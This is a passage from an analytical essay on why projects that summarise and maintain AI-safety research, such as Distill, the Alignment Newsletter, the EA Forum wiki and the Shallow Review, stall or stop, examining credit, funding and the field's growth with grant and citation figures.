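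The hours alone don't look like enough to have exhausted Distill's whole team. By its editors' figures, mentoring for the first 12 papers took between 240 and 960 hours if all of them fell in the usual range, and several people shared that work. Shah spent a similar number of hours on the first year of his newsletter, mostly alone, and continued for three more years. The comparison is rough, because much of Shah's time went to reading he would have done anyway, and Distill's editors also spent time on articles they never published.

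The editors put much of it down to conflicting goals. An editor who had championed an article for weeks, and worked closely with its author, then had to decide whether to reject it. Editors often did enough work on an article to deserve authorship, and some authors offered it. Accepting would have rewarded them properly for the first time, but editors can't independently judge a paper they co-wrote. The editors were also among the few people who liked making such articles, so they wrote a fair share of what Distill published. Some critics called this corrupt, and the team held back several editors' articles that it thought readers would have valued.

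They had also set themselves an impossible standard. They estimated that the invisible work on an early article, often 50 hours or more, was comparable to writing a short article themselves, and they had never settled how much help they owed each author. As a result, they constantly felt they were falling short.

By 2021 Distill's editors had also stopped believing that a journal was needed. They had found that institutions with liberal views on publishing took a good article seriously wherever it appeared, while conservative ones ignored it even if it was in a journal. They now thought such articles were scarce because each one took a lot of effort and a rare combination of scientific and design skill. They expected most authors to do better by publishing on their own websites, and left Distill's template free for anyone to use.

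The editors were exhausted and giving up the project when they gave this account, and they had reason to prefer saying that the journal was a mistake to saying that they had run out of energy. But much of the account was on record before they stopped. The 2018 update, written while the team was planning to expand, already described editors trapped in "paralyzing dual roles". The editors also stopped believing that the journal was a good source of credit, which is harder to check because they gave no figures on how employers had treated people who published in Distill.

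The editors considered handing Distill over and decided against it. They wrote that much of its value came from a "weird and idiosyncratic vision" that they wanted to preserve, and they preferred ending the journal to continuing it with weaker editing. They also worried that Distill was discouraging other people from starting something similar and better. So although burnout explains why these editors left, the journal ended because they chose not to look for new ones. People who make something distinctive seem to find it hard to imagine anyone else running it. Gooen had similar doubts about a takeover of QURI, and Shah's opinions had made his newsletter hard to pass on.

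### The argument about credit

Distill was testing an idea from an essay it published in March 2017. *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017) compared a field of research to a mountain that each newcomer has to climb before adding a stone to the top. Chris Olah, who wrote most of the essay and was one of Distill's editors, thought much of the climb was a debt rather than the sign of progress most people take it for. In his view, researchers had left their ideas half-digested and badly explained, which made the climb harder for everyone who came later.

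The essay considers a group of N people who all want to follow one another's work. Each person spends some effort *a* on explaining their own ideas and some effort *b* on understanding each colleague's, a total of a + b(N − 1), so as the group grows, understanding takes up most of the effort. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 101 researchers, and that 20 more hours spent on explaining would cut the time each colleague needs from two hours to one. If everybody does this, each person spends 20 more hours explaining and saves 100 hours of understanding. But a researcher who does it alone spends the 20 hours and saves none, because only the other 100 save time. So although the group gains from good explanations, each member has a reason to leave the work to others unless the group rewards it.

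Olah and Carter thought most good researchers neglect explanation because it isn't worth taking time away from getting new results, not because they want their work to look difficult. They believed that plenty of people would like to do distillation but had no career path, nowhere to learn and few role models. The underlying problem was that "their work isn't seen as a real research contribution". Refining an idea can take as much understanding as discovering it, so less skilled writers can't do the work, and one person writing a textbook can't polish every idea in a field. Olah had received a good deal of informal support for his own explanations, but he described such support as unreliable and hard to build a career on.

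One sympathetic reader of the essay, the blogger drossbucket, would have liked to do this kind of work but wrote in *Research debt, double distilled* (2017) that the external rewards were so poor that nobody would do it except for love of the subject.

Five years later, John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, applied the argument to alignment in *Call For Distillers* (2022). He complained that many technical researchers in the field were bad or mediocre at explaining their results, and that explaining was slow even for those who could do it. One of his own posts came out about two months after he had worked out the rough mathematics because explaining it took so long, and he still didn't think the explanation was very good. He proposed two jobs. An independent distiller would pick published research and explain it, as Rob Miles does in his YouTube videos on AI safety. An adjunct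 distiller would work with a particular researcher or team and write up their ideas for them.

Wentworth's case for distillers rests more on division of labour than on fairness to them. If a researcher would need two months to explain a result, someone else who explains it well frees those months for research. He expected many distillers to go on to do their own research, and thought this a good strategy. It is less good for the supply of distillers, because those who learn the field best are then the most likely to leave. Shah took the same path, after the Alignment Newsletter had made him known in the field.

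A comment under the post suggests that distillation can even damage a reputation. The commenter had asked a Reddit forum for academics about a plan to rewrite a chapter of the *Handbook of the Biology of Aging* in livelier language, crediting the original author, and many replies accused them of plagiarism. Some people were angry because they assumed the chapter was for a scholarly journal, but the anger continued after the commenter explained that it wasn't. Another commenter replied that academics generally like it when people try to understand their work, which is probably true when the work being explained is their own. One Reddit argument isn't much evidence, but it shows that some academics will treat a rewritten explanation as copying.

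The LessWrong post *How to get people to produce more great exposition* raised a different objection, in reply to Wentworth's post and to a student distillation contest announced later the same month. It argued that encouragement and money will produce more explanations, but mostly mediocre ones, because almost nobody knows how to write a good explanation reliably. It proposed studying explanation as a science to work out what makes it succeed. Wentworth agreed, and wrote that his own post had not addressed the main bottleneck. Another researcher commented that most of the distillation he had seen in the community, including some of his own, was useful practice for its author and "completely useless for most other people".

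This agrees with what Distill's editors concluded in 2021. After four years of giving researchers credit for explaining, they found that skill and effort were scarcer than credit. It also fits what happened at Arbital, where two unusually gifted people wrote the guides that readers loved. But researchers may lack the skill because it isn't rewarded. They practise what gets them hired, and if explaining got them hired, more of them would presumably be good at it.

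### How often researchers cite reviews

Academic credit comes mainly from citations, and reviews, the most established form of synthesis, are cited more than original research. This counts against the claim that synthesis goes unrewarded. *Overcitation and overrepresentation* (Miranda and Garcia-Carpintero, 2018) compared reviews with original research articles in the 35 largest subject categories of a major citation index. Reviews received 2.95 times as many citations on average, with the ratio ranging from 1.34 to 6.74 across fields. Among the most highly cited 0.1% of papers and above, the share of reviews rose from 16–18% in 1990 to around 40% in 2010.

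Some of those citations would otherwise have gone to the research that the reviews cover. *Creative Destruction* (McMahan and McFarland, 2021) examined about 5.9 million articles from 1,155 journals, published between 1990 and 2016. It counted everything in the Annual Reviews journals, whose editors invite experts to survey their fields, as a review. Around 509,000 of the articles had been cited by at least one of these reviews.

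McMahan and McFarland studied what happens to an article's citations after a review cites it. Simple before-and-after counts would mislead, because citations rise for about five years after publication and then fall anyway, and because reviewers pick articles that are already attracting notice. The two researchers therefore fitted a statistical model to a sample of about 144,000 articles, each with at least ten years of records. The model gave each article its own curve of rising and falling interest, and adjusted for its journal, subject and length. It also adjusted for how likely a review was to include the article, measured by how often the article had been cited alongside others that reviews had picked up. The counts excluded citations from the reviews themselves.

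In the model's baseline estimate, an article gets about 11% fewer citations in every year after its first review, and about 30% fewer after its third. The effect varies widely with the kind of article. Among articles that reviews had actually cited, the median loss was nearly 40% for each review. Around 30% of articles gained citations, though only about an eighth of those more than doubled them. Later authors typically cite the review instead of the individual articles.

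The articles that gained tended to link separate groups of researchers. Clancy's *Literature reviews and innovation* describes how, after a review, the literature falls into fewer separate clusters and a few hub papers connect most of the rest. Reviewers therefore help decide which papers a field will remember, as well as collecting citations that would have gone to others. Both effects are statistical associations, and a reviewer may sometimes choose a topic just as researchers are losing interest in its older papers, but the adjustments make it hard to attribute a loss of this size entirely to that timing.

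Some academics appear to have noticed this advantage. Times Higher Education's *Reviews leave original work short-cited* reports a concern that researchers had written reviews about Covid-19 to collect citations without doing any research. McMahan acknowledged that some of these reviews might be little more than lists of links, but thought that many would shape the field.

So the general claim that synthesis earns no credit is wrong. A signed review in a good journal earns a lot, possibly more than the research it covers. Distill articles did well on this measure too. But both studies used indexes of journal articles, so neither covers anything like a newsletter or a wiki, and seven of the nine projects published on forums, by email or on their own websites. The experts who write for Annual Reviews were already prominent when invited, so some of their citations reflect who they are. An employer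 may also count a much-cited review for less than a much-cited discovery, which was the original complaint.

Judging by these numbers, credit seems to depend on how people arrange the work. A review has named authors and a date, and other researchers can cite it. The Distill editors who gave 50 hours to someone else's article got nothing to put on a CV, even when the article became famous. Arbital's pages were written collectively, and it was hard to see who had contributed. An author gets the credit for a review when it first appears, and correcting it two years later adds little, however much readers need the correction. If so, people will always write surveys of alignment research, but it will be harder to find people to maintain them.

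### Paid distillation since 2022

Wentworth's call had some effect. A Rethink Priorities employee replied that the organisation was hiring researchers whose duties would include some distillation. The student contest followed within weeks. In August 2022 *Another call for EA distillers* asked for a dedicated person or small team to summarise important ideas across the effective altruism movement. Rethink Priorities' weekly forum summaries, which began the same year, were close to what it described.

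One LessWrong commenter found a good deal of the resulting work disappointing. Organisers had added distillation to contests and training programmes, where beginners wrote explanations as a way to learn. This was sensible for the beginners, but it filled the site with weak explanations, and the commenter had started to flinch at the word "distillation" in a title. Wentworth had asked for people who would specialise in distillation, but most of the distillations came from people on their way to other work.

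The second explanation doesn't fit the forum summaries well, because they ended even though their writer was paid and enjoyed the work. Lack of credit may still have played a part, since an organisation that valued summaries as highly as research might have offered the writer a promotion without a change of job, but this is only a guess.

Evidence about careers since then is thin, and most of it is discouraging. Wentworth had told would-be distillers to apply to two funders. One, the FTX Future Fund, collapsed in November 2022 along with the cryptocurrency company behind it. The other, the Long-Term Future Fund, is closing down, and EA Funds, which runs it, is launching something new, according to a notice shown beside *Issue with AI alignment*, an unrelated Effective Altruism Forum post. *Distilling Research at Scale* (Topos Institute, April 2025) still presented Distill as the model nearly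 four years after its editors had stopped, and expressed hope that new tools would narrow the gap between research and its readers.

Software might weaken this explanation in time. If the main obstacle is the labour of writing, software that does the writing should remove it. The Longterm Wiki is an early trial of this. So far, software has taken over the writing, but the wiki still needed a maintainer, Gooen, to direct it.

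## Third explanation: nobody pays for upkeep

Software may take over the writing, but somebody still has to pay the person who directs it. The third explanation is that hardly anybody will. Funders pay to start projects and to produce new research, because both give them something to show when the grant ends. Another year's funding for an existing wiki only makes it slightly less out of date. So the money runs out soon after the launch, and the wiki is then maintained by volunteers or not at all.

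If this explanation is right, projects should lapse when their grants end, and their makers should have asked for more money and failed to get it. We can check both in grant records. The fullest records are for a wiki about effective altruism, which is not one of the nine projects. Its funder published the reasons for funding it and then paid for an outside evaluation.

### The wiki on the Effective Altruism Forum

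The Centre for Effective Altruism, a non-profit, runs the Effective Altruism Forum and its wiki. The wiki shares its pages with the forum's subject tags. Pablo Stafforini, who had been in the movement since it began and had written for Wikipedia for many years, was paid to write the wiki. The Long-Term Future Fund gave him $17,000 in 2020. In April 2021 the EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for resources for the whole movement, renewed the grant with $34,200 for six months. A little over half was his salary, and the rest was for assistants and contractors.

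In the EA Infrastructure Fund's *May 2021* (2021), fund manager Max Daniel wrote that his biggest doubt about the project was that "most similar projects seem to fail". He said that hardly anyone reads them, the content is poor, or their makers mostly abandon them after a couple of months. He listed EA Concepts, PriorityWiki, the LessWrong wiki and Arbital, and he would have liked an analysis of why such projects had failed and an argument that this one would be different. He was also unsure who should pay in the long run. Volunteers might eventually manage alone, several funders might each give a fair share, or a new organisation might raise money from many donors. The fund would consider another renewal or an "exit grant" after six months.

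A reader replied that Daniel had left out the most recent comparable case. LessWrong had started a new wiki as part of its tagging system, and people were still using and editing it after several months. Another commenter was fairly confident that it would survive, because the tags were built into the pages that LessWrong's readers see every day. The forum's wiki copied much of this design. This is a fair exception, but the design mainly helps attract readers, and somebody still has to write the text.

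The people planning the wiki had given less thought to upkeep. In a forum discussion in early 2021, an anonymous commenter with experience of an employer's internal wiki warned that upkeep would never end and would grow with the number of pages. The CEA employee working with Stafforini had estimated that volunteers could keep the wiki running with 15 to 20 hours a month. When the commenter pressed him, he said that was a bare minimum. For a wiki of 500 articles to flourish, he would want about three hours per article per year, or 125 hours a month. He said he had not worked out the volunteer-only version in detail because Stafforini had a grant for many months to come.

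By the end of 2021 Stafforini was tired. *External Evaluation of the EA Wiki* (Sempere, 2021), which Stafforini and Daniel had commissioned from QURI, reports that he usually worked 35 hours a week on the wiki but for some months had managed about 20, perhaps because he felt that people didn't appreciate it. Together, readers spent about 34 hours a week on the wiki, roughly as long as Stafforini spent writing it. Each page view had cost about 75 cents, compared with about 10 cents for a view of one of Rob Miles's videos on AI safety. Volunteers had written 18,000 of the wiki's 115,000 words. An editing festival had mostly failed to turn newcomers into regular editors, and apart from Stafforini and one other enthusiast, nobody in the evaluation's table had made more than 49 edits.

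Sempere didn't treat the reading hours as decisive, since a good reference work can save people a lot of time even if they spend little time reading it. He thought it might take a few years to tell whether the wiki had succeeded, but each grant had paid for only about six months. This mismatch is the strongest point in favour of the third explanation, because a reference work becomes useful slowly and short grants require early evidence of its value.

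What happened next fits this explanation less well, because the wiki still had money. Sempere concluded that the wiki was probably worth funding but that Stafforini might be able to find more ambitious work. The fund acted on both conclusions. In *September-December 2021*, Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues recorded a third grant of $31,300 for five months, under which Stafforini would spend 80% of his time on the wiki and 20% exploring other projects that might do more good.

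Funders who ask every good maintainer Sempere's question will often get the same answer, because someone who can write a reference work on a research field can often do research too. The question is reasonable for the maintainer, but it is less helpful for the reference work unless the funder also looks for a successor.

In January 2022, Stafforini wrote in a reply to *Do you use the EA Wiki?* (Young, 2022) that he planned to write fewer entries and explore creating an encyclopedia of effective altruism, with articles by invited experts, modeled on the free online *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. He went on to direct Tlön, a small non-profit that translates writing about effective altruism. On his website's *About* page, he says he now works at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, and is no longer active on the forum. He doesn't mention the encyclopedia there.

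Stafforini's departure left no vacancy, because the fund had made its grants to him and not to a post at CEA. Around the time of the evaluation, a member of the forum's staff who was also leaving put readers' suggestions for the wiki into a handover document, in case the next person wanted to work on it. During 2025 CEA cut the staff working on the forum from about five full-time posts to about two, according to *Moving on from the EA Forum* (2026), by the head of its online team. Nobody seems to have had Stafforini's job since he left. Funders did pay for the wiki's upkeep, three times, but they paid a particular person, and the upkeep stopped when he moved on.

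### AISafety.info after its fellowships

AISafety.info comes closer to the usual version of the explanation. Rob Miles started the site, and by 2023 its team had been building it for three years. That year the team began paying people to write. *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship* advertised the first round, which offered up to five writers three months' work. AISafety.info then announced a second round, from July 3 to October 2, with at least five places at $2,500 a month for full-time work. At that rate, five full-time writers cost $37,500 for three months.

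Longterm Wiki's *Stampy / AISafety.info* lists two completed fellowships, with more planned if money can be found, but no third had followed by February 2026. It credits the two fellowships with a significant portion of AISafety.info's 280 or so published answers. Hundreds of other answers exist only as drafts. A language model wrote the Longterm Wiki page, so its details need some caution. The page rates AISafety.info's maintenance as "Active" partly because of the paid fellowships, although the second had ended more than two years earlier.

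Funding for AISafety.info paid for a burst of writing and then stopped, as the explanation predicts. Losing the paid writers seems to have slowed the site without closing it. Volunteers maintain it, individual donors and occasional grants help with the costs, and a charity called Ashgro gives it a legal home. Its subject probably helps too, because an answer to a basic question, such as why an AI might resist being switched off, goes out of date more slowly than a summary of last month's papers.

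### QURI and the funds that closed

Ozzie Gooen's account of raising money for QURI is the most direct testimony from a maker. In a comment under *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, he told Dawn, a commenter interested in taking QURI over, that it had mostly asked for much less than $1 million, one year at a time. He said most effective altruism funders had come to focus on areas such as technical AI safety and biological risk, and that his own kind of work, software and research to help people reason better, had been harder to fund. The FTX Future Fund took an interest for a while, and Coefficient Giving later had a fund for forecasting, but both funds closed fairly quickly.

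He thought that new money from Anthropic and similar sources might change this, but in June 2026 he hadn't seen it happen. Dawn had suggested turning QURI into an incubator for new projects. After seven years of looking for money, he warned Dawn that it is easy to create organisations that then have nowhere to go.

Customers could not easily replace funders. When people asked Gooen why he hadn't turned QURI's calculators into a business, as they often did, he answered that the market was small, that building a large company would probably have required moving to another product, and that chasing sales would have hurt his main aim of helping altruistic researchers. He was also much more motivated by working with non-profits than by selling to companies. A curated reading list for alignment researchers would have the same problem, with even fewer possible customers.

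QURI ended up in the opposite situation from the one this explanation predicts, because it had money set aside for upkeep but stopped new work. However, that upkeep is mostly servers, which Gooen expects to get cheaper, whereas a survey or newsletter needs someone's time.

### What a year of upkeep costs

We can estimate the cost of that time from Shah's records. In the Alignment Newsletter's first year, each weekly issue took 15 to 20 hours, including the volunteers' help. We can use the hourly rate that the EA Infrastructure Fund paid for the evaluation of the wiki. According to Daniel and colleagues, the fund gave QURI $1,700 for 30 hours of Sempere's time, which is about $57 an hour, or $118,000 for a full-time year. The table applies that rate to the newsletter and to CEA's two estimates for the wiki.

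| Work | Hours a year | Cost at $57 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Newsletter, all the work | 780 to 1,040 | $44,000 to $59,000 |
| Alignment Newsletter, only the hours beyond Shah's own reading | 300 to 400 | $17,000 to $23,000 |
| Forum wiki, bare minimum | 180 to 240 | $10,000 to $14,000 |
| Forum wiki, 500 articles in good order | 1,500 | $85,000 |

*April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Long-Term Future Fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, an average of about $37,000. A full year of the newsletter would have cost as much as 1.2 to 1.6 average grants. If the writer had needed pay only for the extra hours, as Shah might have, one average grant would have more than covered the year. Over those 16 months, the newsletter would have cost roughly half of one per cent of what the fund paid out.

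So the newsletter was affordable, but the wiki was less so. Keeping 500 articles in good order for one year would have cost slightly more than Stafforini's three grants combined, which totalled $82,500. Selling the service would not have closed that gap. Sempere guessed that a few organisations might pay $100 to $500 a month to have their posts sorted and worked into the wiki, but the 2021 grant came to $5,700 a month. Matching that would have taken twelve customers paying $500 each.

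The cost of producing Shah's newsletter depends heavily on the hourly rate. At the rate of about $14 an hour that AISafety.info's fellows earned, a year of it would have cost only $11,000 to $15,000. But the fellows were learning to explain questions that already had fairly settled answers, while readers valued the newsletter for a researcher's opinion of new papers. Someone whom an AI company wanted to hire would probably cost more than $57 an hour.

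The larger difficulty is that upkeep needs new funding every year. The EA Infrastructure Fund accepted just under 71% of the applications it considered in the four-month periods before and after its third grant to Stafforini. If a maintainer had a 71% chance each year and the decisions were independent, four applications in a row would succeed about one time in four. At the 50% that Bergal and colleagues reported for the Long-Term Future Fund, it would be one time in sixteen. Real odds are better, because funders already know a project they have paid for before, and Stafforini succeeded every time he is known to have applied. But a researcher with a job offer can take the job instead of reapplying every year, so uncertain funding may push people out even when no funder ever turns them down.

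### What funders pay for now

Some funding for synthesis has become available since 2025. Coefficient Giving supported the 2025 Shallow Review, so at least one large funder will pay for a new edition of an existing work. An annual review suits funders better than a wiki because each edition is a finished, dated product.

Rethink Priorities also commissioned a survey in 2025 from Michael Dickens, a researcher and writer. In its summary at the front, the organisation argues that the field needs "repeated fast, rigorous scans" of what exists, what works and where money is concentrated, but it commissioned a single report. Dickens had three months and was asked to cover all of AI safety and governance, but he chose two areas, advocacy about the extreme risks of AI and the effects of advanced AI on animals.

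Dickens left technical research out of his report partly because it already gets considerably more money than policy work, and partly because others were already looking for neglected research ideas. He named four bodies that had recently invited research proposals: the UK AI Security Institute, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and the AI Safety Fund. He did not seriously try to estimate total research spending, so we can't work out from his report what fraction goes to synthesis. But the funding he describes may explain why a capable person would find it easier to get paid for research than for keeping track of other people's.

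### Projects that had money and stopped anyway

Several of the lapsed projects had money or could have had some. Shah could pay his contributors, Arbital had money from investors, and Larks was offered a bounty. When Shah, Andreev and Distill's editors explained why they had stopped or slowed down, none of them gave a funder's refusal as the reason.

A supporter of the third explanation could answer that most of this money was for something other than lasting upkeep. Arbital's investors were backing a young company they hoped would grow. Shah's payments went to contributors, but the newsletter depended on Shah, who was still fitting it around his research. A bounty pays for one more piece of work. None of these offered a maintainer a secure job keeping a reference work current, so they don't show that such a job would have failed to keep someone. A weaker answer is that people who expect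 a refusal never apply for funding, which is plausible but hard to check.

The end of the forum summaries is harder to explain by a lack of funding. Rethink Priorities had paid for them as part of an ordinary salaried job and has not mentioned needing an outside grant renewed to continue them, but it still let them end.

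## Fourth explanation: the field outgrew the people covering it

The fourth explanation is that projects stop because there is more research to read every year, and even a well-paid maintainer has limited hours. Someone starts a newsletter or database when one person can still read nearly everything that matters. A few years later, the same effort covers a much smaller share of the research, readers can no longer rely on the project to follow the field, and the maintainer gives up.

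### What the arithmetic predicts

Coverage, the share of new research that a project takes in, depends on three quantities:

coverage = hours available ÷ (hours per item × number of items)

Suppose a field produces 800 items a year, roughly the number of links in the 2025 Shallow Review, and a curator spends an hour on each. That takes 800 hours a year, about what Shah put into the first year of the Alignment Newsletter. If the field grows by 20% a year and the curator's hours stay the same, coverage falls to 83% after one year, 69% after two and 58% after three. It reaches half after log 2 ÷ log 1.2 ≈ 3.8 years. To keep covering everything, the curator would need 20% more hours each year, and after about five years the work would be a full-time job.

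This decline is gradual, so the formula doesn't explain why a project stops in a particular month. It does predict that a maintainer with fixed hours will narrow the project, by leaving out topics or spending less time on each item. Shah did narrow the Alignment Newsletter before it stopped. But he also chose to write longer explanations, which would have reduced his coverage even if the field hadn't been growing.

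The argument that falling coverage makes a publication stop assumes that partial coverage is hardly worth having. That is reasonable for a database, which people search partly to learn that something doesn't exist, but doubtful for a digest. Ten well-chosen posts a week are at least as useful when there are twice as many posts to choose from, since readers then need the selection more. Rethink Priorities' forum summaries ended even though they covered only the top posts, so growth made it harder for a post to get in without adding much to the writer's hours.

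This explanation also assumes that the total hours spent on curation stay fixed, although a growing field has more people who could share the work. If researchers kept spending the same fraction of their time on curation, and each kept producing the same amount of research, coverage would hold steady however fast the field grew. So the explanation works only if newcomers do less than their share of curation. The most likely reasons are poor credit and insecure pay, which belong to the second and third explanations.

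### How fast the field is growing

Arb Research put the field's growth at around 20% a year but did not say how it reached that figure. The figure is close to an estimate by Stephen McAleese, an author of the 2024 Shallow Review, so the two may not be independent. For *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), McAleese listed 70 organisations doing technical safety research and estimated each one's full-time staff from team pages, LinkedIn and recent publications. His total was about 600 people, up from his estimate of 300 in 2022. An exponential curve fitted to the data gave annual growth of 21% in staff and 24% in organisations.

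The fitted growth rate for staff is probably too low, because inflated early figures make the curve flatter. McAleese gave each organisation its present size for every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers appear in the data from 2010 onwards. A commenter who was in the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing research on extreme risks from AI. The model estimated about 50, which McAleese agreed was too high. An increase from 300 to 600 in three years would mean growth of 26% a year, but part of that increase comes from organisations he left out in 2022.

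A maintainer has to read papers, and the number of papers can rise faster than the number of staff. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a project from 2026, used a language model to read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. The model labelled 2,328 of them as AI safety papers, including 9 from 2019, 48 from 2022, 101 from 2023, 370 from 2024, 744 from 2025 and 999 from 2026, before that year's NeurIPS had taken place.

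The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, counts AI safety research much more broadly. *The state of global AI safety research*, from ETO, estimates that about 30,000 articles related to AI safety were published between 2017 and 2022, and that the yearly number grew by 315%. ETO's newer country figures, in *AI safety*, show growth of 66% between 2019 and 2024 for articles with an American author and 365% for those with a Chinese author. The table converts these figures to yearly rates and shows how quickly coverage would halve at each rate if the maintainer's hours and the time per item stayed the same.

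| Quantity | Source | Period | Growth per year | Coverage halves in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The technical safety field as a whole | Arb Research | 2025 | About 20% | 3.8 years |
| Staff of technical safety organisations | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | 2010–2025 | 21% | 3.6 years |
| Safety articles, broad definition | ETO | 2017–2022 | 33% | 2.4 years |
| The same, with an American author | ETO | 2019–2024 | 11% | 6.8 years |
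| The same, with a Chinese author | ETO | 2019–2024 | 36% | 2.3 years |
| Safety papers at three conferences | *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | 2024–2025 | 101% | 1.0 year |

The conference count probably exaggerates the growth of the literature. It leaves out preprints, workshop papers, company reports and blog posts, which make up a large part of safety research, so some of the rise may be work that researchers would once have posted on a forum and now send to conferences. The count is presented as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream machine learning. Even so, 20% a year looks like a cautious estimate of the growth in papers.

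The size of the field also depends on what a curator counts. ETO's definition includes algorithmic fairness, gender bias and explainable machine learning, and under it safety made up 2% of AI research. The conference project put those subjects in separate categories and found that safety made up 0.7% of papers accepted between 2019 and 2022. An overwhelmed curator can therefore restore high coverage by narrowing the definition, as long as readers accept the new one.

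Curators may have more trouble with the change in who does the research than with the growing number of papers. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the conferences had a link to one of the safety organisations, training programmes or funders on a list that the project's makers had drawn up. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers whose text they could retrieve had one. They think they missed about a tenth of such links, which is too few to explain the fall. A curator who finds work by following known researchers and reading the Alignment Forum will miss a growing share of the research. At the end of 2024, technicalities and colleagues wrote that it was hard to find all the people who didn't post on the forums.

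Most of the conference growth came too late to explain the early lapses. Distill, Larks's review, the bibliographic database and the Alignment Newsletter all published their last work between May 2021 and July 2022. The three conferences accepted 31 safety papers in 2021 and 48 in 2022. Much more work appeared on forums, but Riedel and Deibel counted only 161 pieces of technical work for 2020 from the organisations they followed, even with blog posts included. One person could read that much in a year. Shah did mention the rising number of papers when he fell behind in 2019, so growth may have added to his load, but it seems unlikely to have overwhelmed him. The Shallow Review began in 2023, just before the steepest rise, and is still going.

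### How the Shallow Review kept up

The Shallow Review had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. Its makers explained the last increase by saying, "We looked harder and the field has grown."

If the field grew by 20% in 2025, the same effort as in 2024 would have turned up about 360 links, and the other 440 came from harder searching. If the field doubled, as the number of conference papers did, the same effort would have turned up 600, and the other 200 came from harder searching. So harder searching accounts for between 40% and 88% of the increase.

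The makers' descriptions of their methods also suggest that the effort grew much larger. For the 2024 edition, technicalities and colleagues spent about an hour on each entry. They collected relevant papers from arXiv and conferences, gathered every Alignment Forum post, and reviewed the top 100 posts by votes and novelty. They chose what to include by "vibes", meaning whether it seemed relevant to them. A year later the team spent two hours on each entry and searched far more systematically, also going through every LessWrong post filed under AI.

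Coverage probably rose even though the time per entry doubled and the field grew, because the project had more hours available. With the same total hours, coverage should have fallen by more than half. Small donors on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, paid for the 2024 edition. Open Philanthropy added to their money and then supported the next edition. The team divided about 70 entries among its members.

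The Shallow Review also has one entry per research agenda, and the number of agendas grows more slowly than the number of papers. It loosely defines an agenda as a set of papers with similar methods, similar aims or the same leaders. A new paper on an existing agenda adds one line to a list. At two hours an entry, 70 entries take 140 hours, or about ten minutes for each of the 800 links. Shah's newsletter summarised papers one by one, so his work grew with every paper he included. The Shallow Review's method saves time but tells readers little about any single paper.

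Organizing a review by agenda doesn't shorten the search, because somebody still has to look at the work that the review leaves out. For 2025 there were 3,300 candidates, about four for every link included. The ratio is rough, because the team added many links by hand, and the review's *Methodology* page also describes a raw collection of more than 2,000 links, of which about 700 were included. If a person needs three minutes to judge a candidate, 3,300 candidates take 165 hours, more than writing the entries. The coverage formula omits this time, which increases with the amount of work that could be relevant.

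The team had collected about 300 links by hand, and the pile was growing fast, when it decided to write programs to download pages, extract details such as titles, and have a language model filter the links and assign them to agendas. The team gave the model one simple task at a time and watched the results closely, but the model's filtering still had systematic omissions. So the team set the filter to discard only clearly irrelevant links, went through the rest by hand, and reclassified the papers itself. It also asked a model to revise the list of agendas to fit the papers, and tried clustering the papers automatically, but neither gave good results.

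Revising that list is a large part of the upkeep. For 2025 the team replaced its main division between controlling models and understanding them with one between "black-box" methods, which study a model's behaviour from outside, and "white-box" methods, which look at its inner workings. It also gave evaluations of models their own top-level section because there were now so many, and it expects to change the list again in later years. Among the conference papers, research on adversarial robustness, which means making models resist inputs designed to fool them, was the largest area from 2020 to 2022. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, overtook it in 2023. A curator who kept the 2021 headings and only added new papers would soon find the headings unhelpful.

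Mistakes also carry over from one edition to the next. A reader of the 2024 edition pointed out that a comment listed as a critique of one agenda was really a summary of it, and said they had reported the same mistake in the 2023 edition. Other readers found duplicate rows in the spreadsheet and a link to a critique that its author had deleted. A researcher whose work had dropped out since the previous year wrote in, and the team put it back. These corrections took the team little work, since the people an entry describes have the strongest reason to check it. The 2025 edition thanks 34 people by name, including Jess Riedel, who had helped build the bibliographic database five years earlier, and Nuño Sempere, who had evaluated the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki.

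As the formula predicts, the review narrowed in some respects as it grew. The 2024 edition acknowledged that leaving out policy work was a bigger omission than it had been a year before. It still gave the public funding of many agendas, and one of its aims was to help funders see what others had already paid for. The next edition dropped the figures, and technicalities and colleagues wrote that the information had been hard to find.

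A review can keep up with its field and still be of little use to someone with an hour to spare. The draft of the 2025 edition ran to about 80 pages, and its team admitted that it was still too long to read. They expected people to search it or use the accompanying spreadsheet. Somebody had told the 2024 team not to do the review at all, because its length would fool people into thinking the field had made lots of progress. The team disagreed, but warned readers that a lot of activity does not mean a lot of progress. A reader with little time needs a short selection, which takes judgement about quality, and the 2024 team said it did not comment on quality.

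The team expects to reach a limit eventually. In the 2025 edition they wrote that a time would come when the list "isn't sensible to do manually even with the help of LLMs", at least at its present level of detail, though they hoped to have found a better format than a list by then. One possibility is continuous updating, which they discussed with readers after publication. In 2024 a reader had suggested keeping the review in a public repository, where researchers would correct or add their own entries. Volunteers would contribute many extra hours, but somebody would still have to check the changes all year. The team now works in a burst that ends on a fixed date, and a permanent duty would be easier to neglect.

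The 2026 edition is not yet due, but the review has one weakness unrelated to the size of the field. QURI and Ozzie Gooen built its website, and QURI has had no full-time staff since the summer.

### Can software do the covering?

AI tools could raise coverage, but if people still did part of the work on each item, a growing field would eventually use up the gain. Some people would argue that the tools have removed the limit, because a model that can read and summarise a paper in a minute brings the hours per item close to zero. If software did nine-tenths of the work on each item, the formula gives a tenfold rise in coverage. A field growing by 20% a year would take more than twelve years to use up that gain, and a field whose number of papers doubled every year would take a little over three.

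The remaining tenth is the checking that people still do. Once drafting takes almost no time, coverage depends on how long it takes to check each item, and faster drafting no longer helps. A maintainer can skip the checking, but then readers have to do it.

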